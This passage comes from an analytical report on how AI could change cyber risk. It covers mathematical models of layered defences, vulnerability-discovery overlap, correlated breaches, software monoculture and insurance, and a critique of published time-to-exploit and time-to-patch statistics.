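Still, the yearly figure roughly shows where the contest stood in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If the group's stock was typical, defenders were finding around 6% of the flaws in a year. With equal effort on both sides, the balance starts to shift towards defenders when they find 50%. At 6%, doubling both sides' effort would have given attackers nearly twice as many zero-days.

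### If everyone searches with similar AI models

Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if researchers use the same techniques. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, and they calculate that more overlap favours the defender. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker is left with an expected 2.5 zero-days if each side finds five flaws independently, and none if both sides find the same five.

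This helps only if the defender searches early enough. If a software maker finds a flaw in March with a widely available model, an attacker with the same model could have found it in February. Some software, such as an old niche product whose maker has closed down, may have no defender searching it. Many attackers using similar tools would then find the same flaw at about the same time, whereas the RAND data suggest that a secret flaw could go undisclosed for years.

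More overlap would also strengthen the case against keeping flaws secret. The value of r in Rescorla's condition would rise, and an agency that kept a flaw secret for its own use could expect others to find it much sooner.

How much AI models overlap in the vulnerabilities they find is an empirical question. Even two people using the same model may find different ones, because they may point it at different parts of a program or one may pay for a far longer search. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, because greater effort initially helps attackers while greater overlap helps defenders. They suggest measuring the overlap between tools to find out which effect matters more.

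### Layers against many attempts

An organisation can do little about a flaw that no defender has found, but it can avoid relying on any single piece of software. An intruder who gets past the firewall may still need a password, and the account that password opens may have too few permissions to reach anything valuable. Lohn calculates how many such defences it takes to withstand very large numbers of attacks, assuming AI makes each attack different.

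Let there be n defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p. If the failures are independent, one attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, and fails with probability 1 − p^n. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn's main example uses poor defences that fail 43% of the time. Ten of them together let through about one attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have roughly a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Against a million attempts, ten defences are almost certain to fail, but about 25 bring the chance back to 0.1%. Each additional defence multiplies the number of attempts an organisation can withstand at the same risk by 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

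| Independent attempts | Defences that keep the chance of a breach near 0.1% (p = 0.43) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 1 million | 25 |
| 1 billion | 33 |

The organisation can also improve its existing defences, but if it has only a few, they must improve greatly. With two defences, keeping the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds at the same 0.1% would require each defence to fail no more than about once in 32,000 tries.

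Lohn acknowledges that defences cost money, slow down work and annoy users, so an organisation can't add them indefinitely. Some systems also have less room for them. A company can put its trade secrets behind many barriers, but a public website may have very few between its visitors and the faulty program.

All of this describes a single, well-layered target. An organisation that lags in security may have only one or two working defences, and far fewer than a million attackers could put it in trouble. If it has two defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach is 64% from five attempts and 98% from twenty. A third defence would reduce the chance from five attempts to 34%, which is much lower but still far from safe.

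### Attackers who take time and attackers who learn

Lohn also considers defences that only slow attackers down. In this delay model, an attacker can eventually get past every defence, but each one takes time, during which the defender may notice the attacker. If detection takes, on average, as long as getting past one defence, the attacker has a 37% chance of passing each defence unnoticed. About 20 defences are then enough against millions of attacks.

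If AI speeds up both sides equally, the chance that any one attack succeeds stays the same, although faster attackers can make more attempts. A change in relative speed matters much more. If attackers become twice as fast and detection doesn't, the chance of passing each defence unnoticed rises to 61%, and the organisation needs about twice as many defences. Lohn gives some reasons to doubt that attackers will gain this much. Many steps in an attack are already automated, others must wait for someone to respond to a fraudulent message, and defenders can slow attacks by requiring human approval for risky actions.

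Slowing attackers down is useless, however, if nobody is watching for them. The intruders at Equifax went unnoticed for 76 days. Without monitoring, adding several more obstacles could only make an intrusion take longer.

The most worrying attackers in Lohn's paper are those that learn from failure. Once such an attacker has beaten a defence, it stays beaten for that attacker until the defender detects the attack and repairs everything. Extra defences now add to the number of attempts required and no longer multiply it. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker fails 19 times on average before beating each defence, or 285 times for fifteen defences. A machine could easily make that many attempts, so the organisation's safety depends on noticing them. If each failed attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, Lohn puts an attacker's chance of getting through undetected at

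u^(n(1 − p)/p)

In his example, the organisation has fifteen defences and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. A single attacker's chance of success is less than one in two million, and the chance that at least one of 100,000 separate attackers succeeds is below 5%.

Lohn's figure of fifteen defences is too optimistic, because the formula treats every attacker as needing exactly the average number of attempts. Some would need fewer, and those are the ones who get in. On these figures, an attempt is about as likely to beat a defence as it is to expose the attacker, so each attacker has a roughly even chance of getting past each defence and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting past all fifteen. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%, and the organisation needs 22 defences to bring it below 5%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, because that is only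 seven more defences than he estimated.

Lohn makes two other simplifications, one that favours attackers and one that favours defenders. He ignores that resetting a password or installing a patch after one attack also shuts out other attackers using the same weakness. He also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. That is reasonable for rival criminals, but one operator running a thousand AI agents could let them all share what any of them discovers.

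### When attempts or defences are not independent

The formula for L assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Lohn points out that this does not hold for worms and other copied attacks, which usually all fail or all succeed against a given target. A million copies of one attack are no more likely to get in than a single copy. Agents that run on the same AI model may fall somewhere in between. If their million attempts amount to only 100 different ones, about 14 defences will protect the target as well as 25 would against a million different attempts. Similarity among attackers therefore helps this one target, although a method that succeeds may also work against every other organisation with the same defences.

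Similarity among the defences is bad for the target. Suppose that one program manages a company's firewall, passwords and monitoring, so that a flaw in it could defeat every layer at once. If the chance that attackers have such a flaw is q, the chance of a breach becomes

L = q + (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p^n)^N)

Adding defences can shrink the second part almost to nothing, but L can never fall below q. If q is 1%, going from 25 defences to 50 against a million attempts reduces the chance of a breach only from 1.1% to 1.0%. To reduce it further, the company has to lower q, for example by using separate administrator accounts or products that don't share code.

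Here q is a single chance covering all the attempts together. If each attempt instead has an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw that defeats every layer, a million attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Defences can also fail together because some attackers are better than others. Lohn gives every defence the same failure probability, p, and calls this a cautious assumption. It is cautious about differences between defences, since two defences that fail 0% and 100% of the time never let anyone through, even though their average failure rate is 50%. But differences between attackers make it more likely that someone gets through every defence than the average p would suggest.

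Suppose that each defence fails 90% of the time against one attempt in a thousand, and the usual 43% of the time against the rest. A million attempts then include about a thousand of the stronger ones. Twenty-five defences stop most of these, but around 70 get through, so the stronger attempts are far more dangerous to a well-layered target than all the ordinary ones combined. The organisation would need more than 130 defences to bring the chance of a breach back to 0.1%.

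## Models of many organisations failing at once

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a breach in any year, and the breaches are independent, there will be ten breaches a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count varies from year to year) of about 3. A year with more than 20 breaches will occur less than once in 600 years on average. The firms might instead all run the same program, with a 1% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in it that lets them into every firm. Each firm's risk is still 1% and the average is still ten breaches a year, but the standard deviation is about 99, because all 1,000 firms are breached in an average of one year in 100 and none are breached in the other years.

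A single firm could not use its own record to tell these situations apart, but they are very different for anyone who has to cover the combined losses. Suppose each breach costs $1 million. In the first case, an insurer with $25 million available each year will almost never run short. In the second, it needs $1 billion. If it charges each firm the expected loss of $10,000 a year, it will take a century to save that much, and there is a 63% chance that attackers find the flaw before then.

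A repair company that can restore 20 firms a year has enough staff for nearly any year in the first case, but would need 50 years to clear the queue in the second. When ten firms are down, a government can lend them experts, and their customers can go to competitors. If every competitor is down too, each breach probably does more damage than it would alone.

Real firms fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two firms' breaches, from 0 for independent breaches to 1 for all or nothing, the standard deviation for n firms is

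√( n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation for the 1,000 firms from 3 to 10. Insuring more firms does little to reduce this variation relative to the average. The yearly total for a million firms would vary by about 1% of its average if the firms were independent, but by nearly 100% with a correlation of 0.01.

The shortage of attackers has limited the total number of breaches as well as protecting individual firms. If attackers have time for only 30 victims a year, 1,000 firms with the same flaw will suffer at most 30 breaches that year. Worms could exceed that limit, and AI that does an attacker's work could remove it for other kinds of attack.

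### Software monoculture

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the world's computers were already close to the all-or-nothing case. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software (the software on people's own computers) sold in the United States in 2002. They compared this dominance to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the whole crop.

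In their view, an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or if it spreads from machine to machine without stopping. A country can concentrate its guards and money on a few unique systems, but not on millions of ordinary computers, whose owners know little about security. Backup computers protect against random faults, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they share with the originals.

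Geer and colleagues also noticed that people who didn't understand patches failed to install them, as did operators of critical systems who could not risk an update that might break something. Known flaws therefore accumulated on both groups' machines. Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations have much the same problem two decades later.

The 2003 report proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, and argued that this would make the risk of monoculture moot. The example of the 1,000 firms suggests a smaller benefit. If half of them switch to a second program with its own independent 1% risk, the standard deviation falls only from 99 to 70, because mass breaches become half as large but twice as frequent. Reducing it to 10 would take about 100 equally popular programs. A stronger reason for the cap is that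 500 firms would still be working after nearly any attack, which matters a great deal if the damage grows faster than the number of victims.

The report's publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, though the association said the conclusions were reached independently. The report suggested that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems, but this figure came from squaring the ratio of code sizes, not from counting flaws.

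Schneier, one of the co-authors, changed his mind about part of the argument. His 2010 essay *Software Monoculture* pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and missing patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of the more than one billion computers it could have infected. If a shared flaw let attackers into only 1% of the 1,000 firms, it would cause ten breaches, which is no worse than an average year.

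This is a good objection to the all-or-nothing case, but AI may weaken it. Differences between machines can stop a worm that does the same thing everywhere. They may do less to stop the kind of attacker Carlini and colleagues expect, which adapts to whatever it finds.

Schneier thought that one system run by experts would be much safer than two run by people who knew each of them less well. He added that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Diversity also costs money. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange between Geer and Dave Aucsmith, Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to run rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one type has a defect.

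These objections are mostly about diversity within one organisation, whereas Geer was worried about a whole country. Each company could standardise on one system while different companies chose different ones, just as an airline can fly a single type of aircraft without every airline choosing the same type. But companies often choose software because everyone else has it. Geer and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft Office, which people needed in order to exchange documents with other Office users.

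Software makers can get some diversity without asking customers to give up a popular product. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommend a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which a program makes each copy of the software slightly different. An exploit that works on one copy may fail on another. But automated diversity can't remove every shared flaw. If the designers forgot to check whether a user has permission to do something, every copy will have the same mistake.

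### When one firm's neglect endangers another

Firms can also fail together because they are connected, even if their software has nothing in common. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies how such connections affect firms' willingness to pay for protection. Its main example is airlines that accept each other's luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to screen. In a computer network, an intruder may enter through one badly protected machine and reach the rest from inside.

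In their example with two firms, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a loss that starts on its own premises. It also has a 10% chance of a loss that comes from the other firm, if that firm is unprotected. A loss costs 1,000, however many times the firm is hit. Protection costs 185 and removes only the risk that starts at home. Each firm's expected cost, including any protection, is then:

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm does not |
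|---|---|---|
| This firm protects itself | 185 | 285 |
| This firm does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm protects itself, protection saves 200 and is worth buying. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only 180, which is less than it costs, because there is a 10% chance that the protected firm will suffer the loss anyway. It is therefore stable for both firms to buy protection and also for neither to buy it, although each firm is 95 worse off when neither does.

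The problem gets worse as a network grows. If p is the chance of a loss that starts at home, q the chance of catching one from each unprotected neighbour, and L the size of the loss, then a firm among n − 1 unprotected neighbours should pay for protection only if it costs less than

p × L × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

With the figures above, protection is worth at most 180 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, 77 to a firm with nine and about 1 to a firm with 49. A firm with 49 unprotected neighbours is almost certain to suffer a loss through one of them, even if it protects itself.

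Small interventions can sometimes lead every firm to protect itself. In the two-firm example, a fine slightly above 5 makes protection worthwhile even for a firm whose neighbour is unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could refuse to deal with firms that don't follow its rules. Ordinary insurance is less effective. Each insurer pays for its own customer's losses no matter who caused them, so it has no reason to reward a customer for making other firms safer. A single insurer covering both firms would have that reason, and could require both to protect themselves.

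In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm that protects itself makes its neighbours safer, but under herd-based security it may send attackers to them instead. The model leaves this out because it treats p and q as fixed, whatever the firms do. The model fits a company and a supplier that can log in to its systems better than two unrelated dental practices with websites.

More frequent attacks could encourage firms to buy protection. If p doubles to 40%, protection saves each firm at least 360, and both will buy it. If instead q doubles to 20%, because intruders get better at moving between connected firms, protection saves only 160 for a firm with an unprotected neighbour. AI could plausibly raise both p and q, so the model doesn't show whether firms would spend more or less.

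### Which risks an insurer can take on

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish two kinds of correlation. Internal correlation is the tendency of computers within one firm to fail together, which affects whether the firm wants insurance. Global correlation is the tendency of different firms in an insurer's portfolio to fail together, which affects what the insurer has to charge.

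Suppose a firm has 1,000 computers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs $1,000. If the failures are independent, the firm will spend around $10,000 a year on repairs and can budget for it. If all the computers fail together one year in 100, the firm faces a sudden bill of $1 million and has a good reason to buy insurance.

The insurer has the same problem one level up. Suppose it covers 1,000 such firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and that keeping capital in reserve costs 10% a year. With independent losses, $15 million on top of the expected claims is plenty, and the insurer can break even by charging $11,500 per firm. If all the firms fail together, it needs another $990 million and has to charge $109,000 to cover an expected loss of $10,000. Few firms would pay that. (These figures are invented, and a real insurer would pass on some of the risk to others.)

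Insurance therefore works best for risks with high internal and low global correlation, according to the summary of the findings in Woods and Simpson's *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts* (2018). Sabotage by an employee, for example, may ruin many of one company's systems without affecting any other company. A worm that uses a flaw in Windows is poorly suited to insurance because it can hit many of the insurer's customers in the same week.

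Böhme and Kataria also estimated both correlations from records of attacks on a network of decoy machines. Before then, the assumption that cyber risks were correlated was based mostly on anecdotes. Attacks on decoys are only a rough guide to insured losses, since a decoy has no backups, customers or repair staff. The data also come from before 2006, so they can't show how correlated attacks are now.

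Diversity among customers can also help an insurer by making claims more informative. Woods and Simpson simulate an insurer that learns from attacks on some customers and tells the others which defences to add. This can raise every customer's net revenue, especially when customers know little about the attackers, but only if they use different sets of defences. If they all have the same defences, the insurer learns little from an attack on one customer that it wouldn't have learned from an attack on any other.

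The simulation runs in rounds, so customers have time to act on a warning. It builds on an older model in which a firm may sensibly put off buying some defences until an attack shows that it needs them. Waiting would work badly if attackers used a new method on every firm in the same week, because the first claims would reach the insurer after most of its customers had been hit.

Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they can't price, and some now do this with AI. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, reports on a September 2026 study of insurers' regulatory filings by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses but most have not taken a position. If an insurer has not taken a position, its customers may not know whether they are covered, and the insurer may be carrying a risk it hasn't priced.

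Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest in the matter, since her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they would need to price AI risks. A report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM is less definite. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), it describes four ways that AI could cause a loss, including an outage at a critical AI provider, and links each to different policies, but does not specify which policy would pay.

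Much of this debate concerns AI that companies use themselves. Whether an insurance exclusion also applies to a break-in by an attacker who used AI would depend on its wording. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges that the risk of one cause producing many AI claims is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, though it expects this to change quickly. But exclusions make the risk manageable only for insurers, because their customers still bear the losses and may all bear them at once.

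### Estimates of very large losses

There is no long record of catastrophic cyber events, so most estimates of their cost start with an imagined event. In a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, a major attack on a financial payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion, according to the Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research group. The figure is an average of three versions of the attack, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years. All three assume that the attack succeeds and causes widespread disruption, so they are useful for asking who would pay but are not evidence that such an attack is likely.

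In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used real payment data to model an attack on one large bank. The attack stops the bank from sending payments for a day while it continues to receive them, so money collects there and other banks begin to run short. If the victim is one of the five most active American banks, the attack affects 38% of the network on average. If the other banks respond by holding on to their own money, the payments that fail to go through could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily economic output.

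In this model, a single successful attack is enough to cause a shortage at other banks, however secure their own software is. The result depends on how long the disruption lasts and on how banks and the authorities respond. For example, a central bank could prevent much of the damage by lending freely the same day.

The best-known recent case of many organisations failing at once was an accident rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which by Microsoft's estimate crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that the public relies on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but repairs took much longer because someone often had to work on each machine in person.

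Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The Lloyd's figure is several hundred times larger, but it covers the whole world economy over five years. CrowdStrike's customers had some advantages over the victims of an attack. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and wanted to help, and nobody was stealing data or trying to undo the repairs.

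Similar failures happen inside the financial system. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), mentions a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and a 2025 outage in TARGET, the euro area's equivalent. Both showed that a technical problem can spill over into core financial markets. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) says widespread outages without a malicious cause have become more important to insurers as critical infrastructure grows more interdependent.

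Insurers don't expect to cover the worst cases alone. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), says that extreme accumulation of cyber losses exceeds what the private sector can carry (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). An insurance company has reasons to want governments to take on the largest losses, but the calculation for the 1,000 firms also supports this view. If governments do end up paying, they will face the same occasional, very large losses that insurers declined to cover.

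### How AI could make failures more or less correlated

AI could make attacks more frequent without making them more correlated. If it raises each firm's yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 5% and breaches remain independent, the 1,000 firms will suffer an average of 50 breaches a year, with a standard deviation of about 7. That would be expensive, but insurers could raise premiums and repair companies could hire more staff. Correlation rises only if AI makes breaches at different firms more likely to fall in the same period.

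Automated vulnerability discovery could make many organisations fail together by letting attackers use one flaw everywhere at once. Adrian and colleagues are most worried about how quickly and widely AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software that many financial institutions share, and less about new kinds of attack. They expect attacks that hit several institutions through the same weakness within a short time to become more likely, but they don't estimate by how much.

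Attackers could also start using many different flaws within the same few weeks, for instance after the release of a much better AI model. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) forecasts that several tools with advanced capabilities will appear, which would make wide adoption easier. Software diversity offers far less protection when attackers exploit many flaws at once.

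The example of the 1,000 firms illustrates this too. Suppose nothing happens in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a new tool gives attackers a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given program. Each firm's average risk is still 1% a year. If every firm uses the same program, the standard deviation is 99, as before. With 100 programs, each used by ten firms, it falls to 31. With a different program at every firm, it is still 30, because the bad years affect all the firms at once. If the risk were 1% every year instead, it would be 3.

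Many companies may come to depend on a few AI suppliers. A fault or security flaw at one supplier could then disrupt all its customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) stresses that such a failure needs no outside trigger, such as a storm, and has no obvious scale of severity that insurers could use to price it. A regulator could also cause one by ordering a model off the market. If companies also use the same AI to watch for intruders, an outage at the supplier could leave them all less protected at the same time.

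AI could also make failures less correlated. An attacker who tailors each attack to its target may break into one firm through a forgotten server and another by deceiving an employee. These failures have less in common, so fixing one shared flaw matters less. But the same ability to adapt could help an attacker exploit a shared flaw despite the kind of differences between firms that limited the Storm worm. Tailoring would reduce correlation if it replaced attacks on shared software, and raise it if it made those attacks more reliable. Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against bespoke systems, which gives some protection to institutions that have them. They also warn that institutions in poorer countries often rely on small suppliers for such software and may wait longer for patches.

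Faster patching of shared software would help more clearly. If a cloud company can find a flaw with AI and fix it for all its customers overnight, attackers have less time to exploit it. But the CrowdStrike outage came from this kind of rapid, central updating. A supplier can reduce the danger by sending an update to a small share of customers first, but the rest then stay exposed to the flaw for longer.

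The models include only some of these possibilities.

| Possible effect of AI | Likely effect on correlation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw used everywhere at once | Higher | Central to Geer and colleagues; described without a calculation by Adrian and colleagues |
| Many flaws used in the same weeks | Higher | Not modelled separately |
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers | Higher | Described without a calculation by Adrian and colleagues and in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* |
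| Attacks tailored to each target | Lower or higher | Not modelled |
| Faster patching of shared software | Lower, apart from faulty updates | Mentioned by Schneier as one reason that worms don't infect everyone |

Kunreuther and Heal model none of the five directly, since the losses in their model start separately at each firm and then spread. Böhme and Kataria treat the two correlations as inputs, so researchers could use their model to calculate how any of these changes would affect the insurance market, once somebody had estimated the size of the change. Estimating it would require records of which firms attackers breached, when, and through which flaw or supplier. A yearly count of breaches would not be enough, because it would be the same for ten breaches through one flaw as for ten through unrelated flaws.

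## Measurements of how fast flaws are exploited and patched

Security companies mostly publish figures for two intervals, time to exploit and time to patch. Time to exploit runs from a reference date, usually the day a patch was released or the day the flaw was published in the CVE catalogue, to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack came first. Time to patch runs from when a fix becomes available to when an organisation installs it. If time to exploit is falling and time to patch isn't, organisations that patch slowly spend more time exposed to attackers who know how to exploit the flaw. These figures don't show which vulnerable organisations attackers tried and which they passed over, and no public record does.

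As of 2026, published figures for how long attackers typically take to exploit a flaw include −7, 0, 5, 80 and 242 days. All five come from real data. They differ mostly because the people who calculated them chose different flaws, dates and averages.

### Three flaws and six averages

Here are three invented flaws, with days counted from the release of each flaw's patch.

| Invented flaw | CVE published | First attack | CISA lists the flaw |
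|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day −30 | Day 1 |
| B | Day 9 | Day 4 | Day 17 |
| C | Day 0 | Day 206 | Day 213 |

Flaw A was a zero-day. Attackers exploited flaw B a few days after its patch, but it was added to the catalogue late. Nobody attacked flaw C for almost seven months. These same events give six different averages.

| Interval, in days | A | B | C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
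| Patch to first attack | −30 | 4 | 206 | 60 | 4 |
| Publication to first attack | −30 | −5 | 206 | 57 | −5 |
| Publication to CISA's listing | 1 | 8 | 213 | 74 | 8 |

The mean depends mainly on C, and the median would be the same even if nobody had attacked C for ten years. Measuring from publication makes it look as if no patch could have prevented attacks on B, although a company that installed the fix within three days would have been safe. Measuring only to the date of CISA's listing hides the month in which attackers used A in secret. An analyst who left out C because it had been known for so long before anyone attacked it would get a mean of −13 days from patch to attack, while one who included it would get 60.

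### Mandiant's falling mean

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which calculates the mean time from a flaw's patch to the first attack. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025 and takes this to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists.

A negative mean doesn't show that attackers exploited most flaws before a patch existed, though they may have. If attackers used one flaw in ten 97 days before its patch and the other nine three days after, the mean would also be −7, even though 90% of the flaws had a patch first. The figure for 2024 is based on only 112 flaws, according to *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by Qualys, which sells patching tools. In a sample that small, one flaw that attackers had used secretly for six months lowers the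 mean by more than a day and a half.

The mean also mixes zero-days with n-days, so it can fall even if neither kind of attack gets faster. Suppose attackers use zero-days 20 days before the patch on average and n-days 80 days after it. The mean is then 30 days if half the sample is zero-days, but zero if four-fifths of it is. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a surge of zero-days doesn't explain the recent fall. Attackers may have exploited n-days sooner, or the sample may include fewer n-days that were exploited slowly. An organisation that wants to know whether faster patching would protect it needs the figure for n-days alone.

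Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating attacks in 2025. Because it learns about attacks largely through its investigations, its data probably over-represent victims that noticed an intruder and could pay for experts. Kutscher says that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not attribute the speed of 2025's attacks simply to AI.

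### Why CISA's list gives conflicting answers

Rapid7 (2026), a security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. For flaws with high or critical severity scores, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 between 2024 and 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. These figures depend on when CISA updates its list, so they would also fall if CISA's staff worked faster. CISA can list a flaw long after attacks begin. *Exploited Before CISA KEV* (Netzer, 2026) describes a flaw in Gogs, a program for storing source code, that attackers had used for 31 days before CISA listed it.

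*The KEV gap* (Kjoelen, 2026) used the same list and found the opposite trend. Among flaws of any severity published since the start of 2022, the median rose from 6 days in 2023 to 9 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 14 so far in 2026. The cut-off date may have caused part of this rise. The oldest flaw that could qualify was less than two years old in 2023 but could be more than four years old by 2026, so the sample increasingly includes the old flaws that Kjoelen wanted to exclude.

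Including old flaws greatly lengthens the measured gap. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, included all 1,732 flaws on CISA's list and found a median of 242 days, with 45% taking more than a year. Much of that delay reflects the list's start date. CISA opened it in late 2021, so a flaw that attackers first used in 2015 could not show a gap of less than about six years. CISA added the flaw behind Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, in May 2026. Tenable's *cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* (2025) gives much shorter gaps, with a median of 10 days and a mean of 50 for CISA's list, and a median of 5 days and a mean of 42 for Tenable's own list.

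VulnCheck avoids one of these problems by looking for the earliest evidence of an attack. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the share of flaws that attackers had used by publication day fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

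So fewer of these flaws were zero-days or close to it, while attackers seem to have exploited the rest sooner. This would fit with AI tools helping attackers work out exploits from patches, but it could also come from a change in who reports attacks. Patchstack, which specialises in add-ons for WordPress websites, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other source, and flaws in website software made up a larger share of the list than in the past.

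### Why the Zero Day Clock falls so steeply

The Zero Day Clock, a website with some famous signatories, shows the most dramatic fall in time to exploit. According to its *Methodology*, the site combines the CISA and VulnCheck lists and groups flaws by the year in their CVE numbers. The median time to exploit is 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025.

Much of this fall would have happened even if attackers had not changed. By the site's last audit, in May 2026, attackers had had eight years to make the first attack on a flaw from 2018, but only about four months for one from January 2026, so the first attack on the newer flaw could not have taken 771 days.

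Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 100 flaws from each year, 40 of them in the first week and 60 spread evenly over the next five years. Someone who looks back after six years finds all 100 and calculates a median of about ten months. Someone who looks after three months finds only 43 and calculates a median of less than a week. The Zero Day Clock's figures for 2026 come from 44 flaws, compared with 483 for 2025, and its mean of 2.4 days for 2026 is very weak evidence of how quickly attackers will eventually prove to have exploited that year's flaws.

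Jericho points out in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. CISA and VulnCheck both started theirs later, so the date recorded for a 2018 attack may be the date someone first wrote it down. For flaws from before 2022, the Zero Day Clock site tries to correct for this by using the dates when exploit code appeared. This presumably helps, but publishing code isn't an attack, so the early and late parts of the series measure partly different things. Jericho also found that the site defines the interval it measures in two conflicting ways, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other when a working exploit becomes available. Another page, which describes the project, uses the second definition and sets negative times to zero, while the methodology keeps them negative.

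Jericho also objects to the starting date, because a CVE entry can be dated much later than when people learned of the flaw. In one extreme case, a 1999 entry covers a flaw in the email program Sendmail that was disclosed in 1983. A late entry can make an n-day look like a zero-day, as with invented flaw B. The site also counts an attack on publication day as a zero-day, even if the patch was already out. When Jericho checked, the site listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on, listed 89. VulnDB is a rival product, but Jericho's reasons for the difference are specific and anyone can check them. Jericho concedes that without the raw data it is nearly impossible to prove how much of the trend is an illusion.

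| Series | Flaws counted | Interval | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws it could date | Patch to first attack | Mean 63 (2018), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | High and critical severity, on CISA's list | Publication to listing | Median 8.5 (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
| Kjoelen | On CISA's list and published since 2022 | Publication to listing | Median 6 (2023), 14 (2026 so far) |
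| Garrity | All additions to VulnCheck's list | Publication to earliest evidence | Median 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | On either list, by year of CVE number | Publication to earliest recorded date | Median 771 (2018), 0 (2025) |

The average time from disclosure to exploitation for serious flaws was three days in July to September 2026, according to newer Rapid7 data reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). A mean that low is possible only if very few of the flaws were first exploited months after disclosure, so either the count includes only recently disclosed flaws or the "average" is a median.

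Despite these defects, the series support the conclusion that attacks on serious flaws in popular software often start within days of disclosure, which leaves little time for monthly patching. It is far less certain how much faster attackers have become since 2018.

### How long organisations take to patch

Mean time to patch can also mislead, because it counts only machines that have been patched, and some never are. Suppose a company has ten servers with the same flaw. It fixes six of them in an average of ten days, and the other four are still unpatched three months later. Its mean time to patch is ten days. If it then fixes a seventh server on day 150, the mean rises to 30 days, even though the company is safer than before.

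Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this by asking what share of the original machines is still open after each period. Machines that nobody has fixed stay in the calculation. It can also use incomplete records, such as a server that drops out of view after a week because its owner stopped scanning it. The standard estimate of the share still open at time t is

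S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

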